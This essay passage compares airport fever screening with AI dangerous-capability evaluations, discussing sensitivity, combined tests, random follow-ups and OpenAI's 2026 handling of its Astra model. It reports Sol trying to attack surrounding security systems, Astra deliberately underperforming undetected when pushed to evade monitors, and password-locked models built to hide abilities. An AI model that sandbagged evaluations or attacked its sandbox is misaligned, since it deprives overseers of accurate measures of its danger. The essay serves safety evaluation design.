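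OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much development a safety pause can delay. By 18 August the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, along with a significant number of smaller jobs that used Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

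Not all of this delay resulted from the decision about Astra. OpenAI was also repairing its defences after the Hugging Face incident, and later described the two-week pause as a response to that. Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, but OpenAI itself said that day only that it "may". The difference matters because the second rule requires a company to act while the risk is still only a possibility.

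The firmer answer came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) combines automated tests with expert-led ones. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol. Experts then tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found and exploited unknown flaws in both. OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models at that level.

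OpenAI released the model two days later. The framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if the company considers its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stronger training against misuse and automatic monitoring whenever the model uses tools. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

If OpenAI had waited for a confirmed result, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker protections. The suspicion turned out to be right, but one case isn't enough to tell how often the same rule would hold back harmless models. OpenAI also made every decision itself, including which tests to use, how to interpret the results and whether its safeguards were good enough.

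#### Negative results about the safeguards

After the release, the public's safety depended on how well the safeguards worked, and much of the evidence for them is also negative results. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

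If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Real use may also differ from the tests. The 9 September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

The system card also reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it does the same by choice. But a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the model could have produced that score on purpose. If deliberate underperformance cut the sensitivity of the better screen from 90 to 45 per cent, a negative result would reduce a 30 per cent chance of danger to only 25 per cent,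 instead of 6.

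## How to design a screen that misses less

Airports and epidemiologists have tried or modelled several ways to catch more infected travellers. Each has a counterpart for AI models, and some would be easier to carry out with AI because developers release so few frontier models.

### Fit the sign to the target

The best sign to screen for depends on the disease. Gostic and colleagues compared fever checks with questionnaires asking travellers about exposure to infection. A fever check finds people who are already ill, while a questionnaire can also find someone infected yesterday, but only if that person knows about the exposure and admits it. The table gives some of the figures behind their model. MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) is a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012.

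| Disease | Known cases with a fever | Known cases aware of their exposure | Average time from infection to illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 influenza | 67–89% | 29% | 2–4 days |
| SARS | 94% | 29% | 6.4 days |
| MERS | 87% | Assumed to be none | 5.2–5.5 days |
| Ebola | 87% | 86% | 9.1 days |

Fever checks found most of the influenza cases that screening detected at every stage of an epidemic. For Ebola and SARS, questions about exposure found at least half of the detected cases while the epidemic was growing, because many infected travellers were not yet ill. Questions didn't help detect MERS, because nobody knew enough about how people caught it.

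In early 2020 airports used thermal cameras to screen for COVID-19. *How effective is thermal scanning at airports?*, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, estimated that the cameras would detect fewer than one in five infected passengers arriving on a 12-hour flight, assuming that other cameras had already checked them at departure. *Effectiveness of airport screening at detecting travellers infected with novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (Quilty, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) gives the final version of the estimate. Of every 100 infected people who planned to fly, departure screening would stop 44, arrival screening would catch 9 more, and 46 would get through. Arrival screening would therefore catch about 16 per cent of those who flew. With no check at departure, it would catch 53 of the 100.

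Even that was probably optimistic. The model assumes that cameras detect 86 per cent of fevers, a figure from Christchurch, where they detected six out of seven. *Assessment of fever screening at airports in detecting domestic passengers* reports that at least 122 infected passengers landed in Okinawa, a group of islands in southern Japan, between May 2020 and March 2021. Fever screening picked out 10 suspected cases, or at most 8.2 per cent.

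Better cameras would not have solved the problem. Quilty and colleagues found that screening would catch more than 90 per cent of infected travellers only if the camera never missed a fever, the infection always caused symptoms, and the incubation period was about a tenth as long as the time from first symptoms to severe illness. For the coronavirus, the incubation period was more than half as long as that time.

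A more advanced test can also be a worse match for the target. In *A fundamental limit to the effectiveness of traveller screening with molecular tests*, Bubar, Middleton and colleagues (2025) modelled tests that detect a virus's genetic material. Under ideal conditions, these tests caught 71 per cent of travellers with influenza but only 3 per cent of those with SARS, who usually feel ill before the test can detect the virus.

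Fitting an AI screen to its target means choosing a separate test for each dangerous capability and checking that the test predicts it. When researchers use a safe task in place of a harmful one, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a minimum standard: results on the safe task should explain more than 25 per cent of the variation in results on similar tasks that the researchers have not yet analysed. The cameras at Narita would have narrowly failed this standard even as a measure of fever, because their readings explained about 20 per cent of the variation in underarm temperature.

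Checking a test this way requires trials with people, and the laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers already consult experts about how an attack might happen and choose tests to match, but they often do too little to check that the tests measure what they should.

### Combine signs that fail for different reasons

A second sign helps most when it catches cases that the first one misses. The figures from Narita show the difference. About 22 per cent of the infected travellers there had a fever of 38°C, and the cameras detected about 51 per cent of such fevers. An airport could add a second camera, or it could ask about exposure. Suppose that 29 per cent of infected travellers know they have been exposed and a quarter of those admit it, as in the 2015 model. If the errors are independent, the results are:

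| Screen | Infected travellers caught |
|---|---|
| One camera | 11% |
| Two cameras | 17% |
| Any number of cameras | At most 22% |
| One camera and a question about exposure | 18% |
| The same, if everyone answers honestly | 37% |

The second camera and the question are about equally useful at first. But the question can also find infected travellers who have no fever, which extra cameras never can, and it would find many more cases if people had less reason to lie. The 17 per cent figure for two cameras is also optimistic, because whatever made the first camera miss a fever, such as cool skin, may also affect the second.

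The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. If each of two tests catches a share *s* of dangerous models, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

share missed by both = (1 − *s*)² + *ρs*(1 − *s*).

If two independent tests each catch 60 per cent of dangerous models, 16 per cent will get past both. If the tests' misses have a correlation of 0.8, 35 per cent will get past both, hardly better than the 40 per cent that one test misses. Two written biology tests may well be this closely correlated, because a model that refuses to answer one will probably refuse to answer the other. The type of training data is a more independent sign, because it does not depend on how the model behaves in a test.

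Combined screens often do worse than such calculations suggest. Gostic and colleagues predicted that Sydney's cameras and declaration cards would catch 32 per cent of infected travellers, but the screens caught about 7 per cent. The same model correctly predicted about 6 per cent for Auckland, but this is weak support for the model because the researchers had used the Auckland and Sydney results to estimate how many travellers answer honestly.

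Each extra sign also adds false alarms. Two independent tests that each flag 10 per cent of harmless models will together flag 19 per cent. Some AI screens already combine signs this way, including METR's template, which covers a model's training data as well as its test scores.

### Set the alarm threshold low

A low threshold for testing probably helped China catch a larger share of its imported cases than Japan did, but with more false alarms. A developer can handle extra false alarms more easily than an airport can. Suppose a developer makes 20 new models or major upgrades a year and 6 of them have a dangerous capability. A screen with 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity would flag about 10 of the 20. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 98 per cent and cut specificity to 40 per cent, the screen would flag about 14. The developer would do roughly five more follow-up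 tests a year and catch one more dangerous model every two years. At up to two weeks per test, the extra tests would take an expert team up to about ten weeks a year.

Vaccaro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to trials that measure how much a model helps people do harm. They want each trial to be large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, compared with 80 per cent in many behavioural studies. They also oppose strict statistical corrections for measuring many outcomes, because these could hide a real risk. If a trial finds no significant effect, they want researchers to show that any effect is too small to matter before calling the model safe.

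Developers can reduce the delay from extra follow-up tests by adding safeguards before they know the results. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers may choose safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible result and finish the detailed tests during a limited release. This works only if the safeguards are as strong as the developer thinks. Extra alarms also help little if the follow-up test checks for the same sign as the screen, as happened at Christchurch.

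### Try the screen on known positives

Developers can test a screen by running it on cases they already know to be positive. Researchers have done this for thermal cameras with feverish hospital patients. Selvey and colleagues cite a review in which the cameras detected from 4 to 90 per cent of fevers. Such studies test the camera but not the whole screen. An airport could hardly test the whole screen, because it would have to send people with confirmed influenza through a crowded arrivals hall to see whether staff noticed them.

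A developer can do the equivalent safely because it can keep a copy of any model that experts have found to be dangerous. Astra is an obvious candidate because OpenAI has confirmed its Critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI could run its ordinary automated tests on Astra, with the usual tools and token budget, to see whether the scores reach the alarm threshold. A developer can also make its own test case by training a model to hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password, then giving the model to testers who don't know the password.

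These checks need only a few days of automated testing, but few known positives are available. A screen with 90 per cent sensitivity has about a 5 per cent chance of flagging 29 positives in a row, so a developer would need to see it flag all 29 to be 95 per cent confident that its sensitivity was at least 90 per cent. Flagging four out of four would show only that sensitivity was probably above 47 per cent.

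Known positives may also be unusually easy to detect, because tests have already detected them. Models made to hide an ability behind a password avoid this problem, but the password may hide the ability in a way that never occurs in ordinary training.

Anthropic has checked that its search of test transcripts found the four incidents it already knew about. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using realistic threat simulations to find out which score on a simpler test corresponds to real danger. This requires putting the same models through both, and the simulations are expensive.

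### Give some cleared cases the follow-up test

The Christchurch study is a model for testing people whom a screen would clear. Priest and colleagues chose a random half of the travellers by marking questionnaires and shuffling them among the others before the flights. This random sample let them estimate how common influenza was among all the travellers, and extra swabs from people with symptoms gave them more infections to study.

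A Canadian programme did something similar during the COVID-19 pandemic. *SARS-CoV-2 molecular diagnosis at airports to minimize travel-related COVID-19 spread* describes an airport laboratory that tested 15,873 samples from people travelling to two sites and found 12 infections. To monitor how well the programme worked, a second laboratory at one of the sites tested 5,765 samples and found one more infection through random testing. If those samples were representative of everyone the airport cleared, the airport missed about three infections and caught about 80 per cent of all infections. Because this estimate relies on a single missed case, the true figure could be anywhere from about 44 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

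The United States also swabs volunteers among arriving travellers, whether or not they seem ill, mainly to look for new variants. According to *Notes from the Field*, staff keep testing cheap by combining one swab from each of up to ten volunteers into a single test, and testing the volunteers' second swabs only if the pool is positive. In August 2023 this method identified a traveller with a new variant, BA.2.86, at Dulles airport near Washington. Volunteers aren't a random sample, but *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* reports that the programme also tests wastewater from aircraft. This wastewater can include waste from people who would never volunteer.

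#### How many cleared models to test

Suppose developers clear 40 models in a year, then give a random sample of them the expert-led follow-up test. The table shows how many they would need to test for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dangerous model, if there are any, assuming the follow-up test never misses. The last column shows how many they would need to test if they had cleared a very large number of models.

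| Dangerous models among the 40 | Share | Sample needed from the 40 | Sample needed from a very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 38 | 119 |
| 2 | 5% | 31 | 59 |
| 4 | 10% | 21 | 29 |
| 8 | 20% | 12 | 14 |

For a large number of models, the sample size *n* is the smallest number that satisfies (1 − *m*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, where *m* is the share of cleared models that are dangerous. With only 40 models the sample can be smaller, because each harmless model tested raises the share of dangerous models among those left.

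Testing a reasonable number of randomly chosen models can therefore reveal a screen that misses many dangerous ones, but to find one or two dangerous models among 40, developers would have to test nearly all of them. At two weeks each, 31 tests would take one team more than a year. If the follow-up test catches only 80 per cent of dangerous models, experts who tested all 40 would still miss a single dangerous model one time in five.

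Developers could reduce the work by copying the Christchurch design, testing every model that scored just below the alarm threshold and a random sample of the rest. Random sampling is better suited to specialised biological models, because there are many more of them. If experts tested 59 of the 1,196 in Epoch AI's survey, chosen at random, and found nothing, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 5 per cent were dangerous, though that could still mean dozens of models.

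None of the company policies described earlier requires random tests of cleared models, although the Frontier Model Forum says developers may run extra evaluations to check their previous findings.

### Test at more than one point

A camera at arrival can detect fevers that began during the flight and fevers that the departure camera missed. Models disagree about how much this helps. In the model by Quilty and colleagues, the two checks together caught 53 of 100 infected travellers, the same number as an arrival check alone. The departure check still protected other passengers by stopping infected people before they boarded.

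Gostic, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated effectiveness of symptom and risk screening*, found a larger benefit. They assumed that a quarter of coronavirus infections were too mild for a symptom check to detect. Once the epidemic had stopped growing, arrival screening caught about a third of infected travellers, and the two checks together caught nearly half. They also assumed less reliable cameras, which leave more infected travellers for a second check to find.

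Both checks miss people who show no sign at either time. While the epidemic was growing, the two checks together typically caught 30 per cent of infected travellers, even if only 5 per cent of infections were too mild to detect. Nearly two-thirds of infected travellers had no symptoms yet and did not know they had been exposed. This is consistent with records of real travellers, in which 75 of 104 imported cases with known dates fell ill after the day they travelled.

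Exit screening has a mixed record. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone checked 36,000 departing travellers for Ebola in August and September 2014, stopped 77 and found no cases. *Exit and Entry Screening Practices for Infectious Diseases among Travelers* (Mouchtouri, Christoforidou and colleagues, 2019) adds that such checks may still have discouraged ill people from flying and helped keep air routes open.

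Laboratory tests before departure seem to have done better. Until 12 June 2022, most travellers to the United States needed a coronavirus test before they flew. *Effect of Predeparture Testing on Postarrival SARS-CoV-2–Positive Test Results Among International Travelers* reports that 17.9 per cent of pooled samples from arriving volunteers were positive in the 12 weeks before the rule ended, and 28.0 per cent in the 12 weeks after. Infection may also have become more common over those months, but the share of positive samples rose across countries and at different levels of infection.

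Even a perfect test misses people who caught the virus too recently. In the model by Bubar and colleagues, testing at departure caught 71 per cent of travellers with influenza but prevented only 60 per cent of the infections they would have caused after the flight, because the travellers it missed had most of their infectious period ahead of them. The researchers conclude that containing a disease requires quarantine with repeated tests.

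#### During training, before release and after upgrades

The right time to test an AI model depends on the danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that criminals with few resources can usually misuse a model only after its release, so developers can leave tests for that kind of misuse until late in development. A model that might act on its own, deceive its testers or be worth stealing could cause harm while still in training, so tests for those dangers need to start earlier.

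Developers can run quick tests during training and look for sudden jumps. Some break a hard task into steps and give partial credit, to see progress before a model completes the whole task. Some are also trying to run the full assessment on a copy saved late in training, and then check with automated measurements that the finished model hasn't changed too much. The Forum considers this method unreliable so far. Finding no dangerous capability in an unfinished model shouldn't clear the finished one, just as a negative swab shouldn't clear someone infected that morning.

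Because a model can become more capable after release, the Forum suggests that developers give each assessment an expiry date. METR's six-monthly retest works similarly. Retesting takes more staff time and computing power.

### Keep a second line of detection

Doctors found most of the influenza cases in New South Wales, so a warning to doctors may do more good than another camera. Selvey and colleagues describe two SARS patients who went to hospitals on the same day, one in Vancouver and one in Toronto. Staff in Vancouver isolated their patient within 15 minutes and wore suitable protection, while staff in Toronto did neither quickly enough. Investigators found that repeated warnings to Vancouver's clinicians had been important in limiting the spread there.

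For AI models, the nearest equivalent is monitoring how people use them. Monitoring can reveal abilities that testers failed to draw out, because users bring their own tools, spend more time and try things that no tester thought of. OpenAI already runs automatic monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Monitoring takes computing power and reduces users' privacy. It also produces false negatives, because someone planning an attack has good reason to hide it, whereas a person with influenza usually wants a doctor to find out what is wrong.

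Companies can use incident reports to share what they learn with the government. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). But developers can report only the incidents they notice, and Anthropic's staff did not notice one incident from January 2026 until August. California's definition of a critical safety incident also mostly covers serious harm that has already occurred, such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, so many early warnings may go unreported.

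#### Models with published weights

A second line of detection is much weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters). The developer can no longer monitor every user, and if someone discovers a dangerous capability, the developer can warn the public but cannot recall the copies.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that a developer that can quickly change or withdraw a model can learn from how people use it and step in if problems appear. This works for harms that build up gradually, but not for a sudden catastrophe. A developer that has published the model's weights can't step in even when the harm is gradual.

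Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for outside researchers to test the model, so they may find a missed capability sooner, but other people would then have to limit the damage. Software companies could repair flaws that the model can exploit, and firms that make DNA to order could check their customers more carefully. A developer could also offer the model through its own servers for several months, monitor its use, and publish the weights only if nothing worrying appears. That would delay the benefits of open release, and a clean record on monitored servers would not rule out dangerous uses after further training. The test before publication therefore has to be much stricter than the test for a model that stays on its developer's computers.

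### When a weak screen is worse than none

Critics of screening argue that a poor screen can do more harm than none, because it gives people false reassurance or uses up money and staff. Skittrall (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 screening*, modelled mass testing of people without symptoms and found that it prevented 70 per cent of transmission under ideal assumptions but only 7 per cent under realistic ones. Transmission was higher when programmes overwhelmed laboratories or made people with minor symptoms less likely to isolate.

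A little false reassurance can cancel out the benefit of a weak screen. Suppose a border check stops 7 per cent of infected travellers. If the other 93 per cent feel reassured and infect just 8 per cent more people than they otherwise would, the check causes more infections than it prevents. Nobody has shown that this happened at airports. *Cochrane corner*, a summary of a research review on coronavirus screening, notes that none of the modelling studies in the review reported on harms. There is better evidence that screening took staff from other work, since nurses at Australian airports came from the same teams that traced contacts.

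An AI screen could do similar damage if a low score led a developer to cancel an expert-led test it would otherwise have run. If expert-led tests never missed, a developer that ran them on a random tenth of its models would catch about 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. A screen with Sydney's sensitivity would catch fewer, although it would usually require fewer expert-led tests.

The objection is strongest against screens used to clear people or models. A cheap screen can still be worth having if it only decides who gets a follow-up test first. *Cost effectiveness and decision analysis for national airport screening options* compared ways to keep the coronavirus out of Uganda in 2020. The most cost-effective of these was to check every traveller for symptoms and test only those who had them, even though this misses everyone without symptoms.

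Under this rule, an AI model with a low score would keep all the safeguards and monitoring that the developer would have used without the screen, and it could still be selected for random follow-up tests. OpenAI's framework is looser, because its committee may recommend no further action after low scores. Screening would save less money under the stricter rule, since developers would still have to pay for precautions on models that the screen had not flagged.
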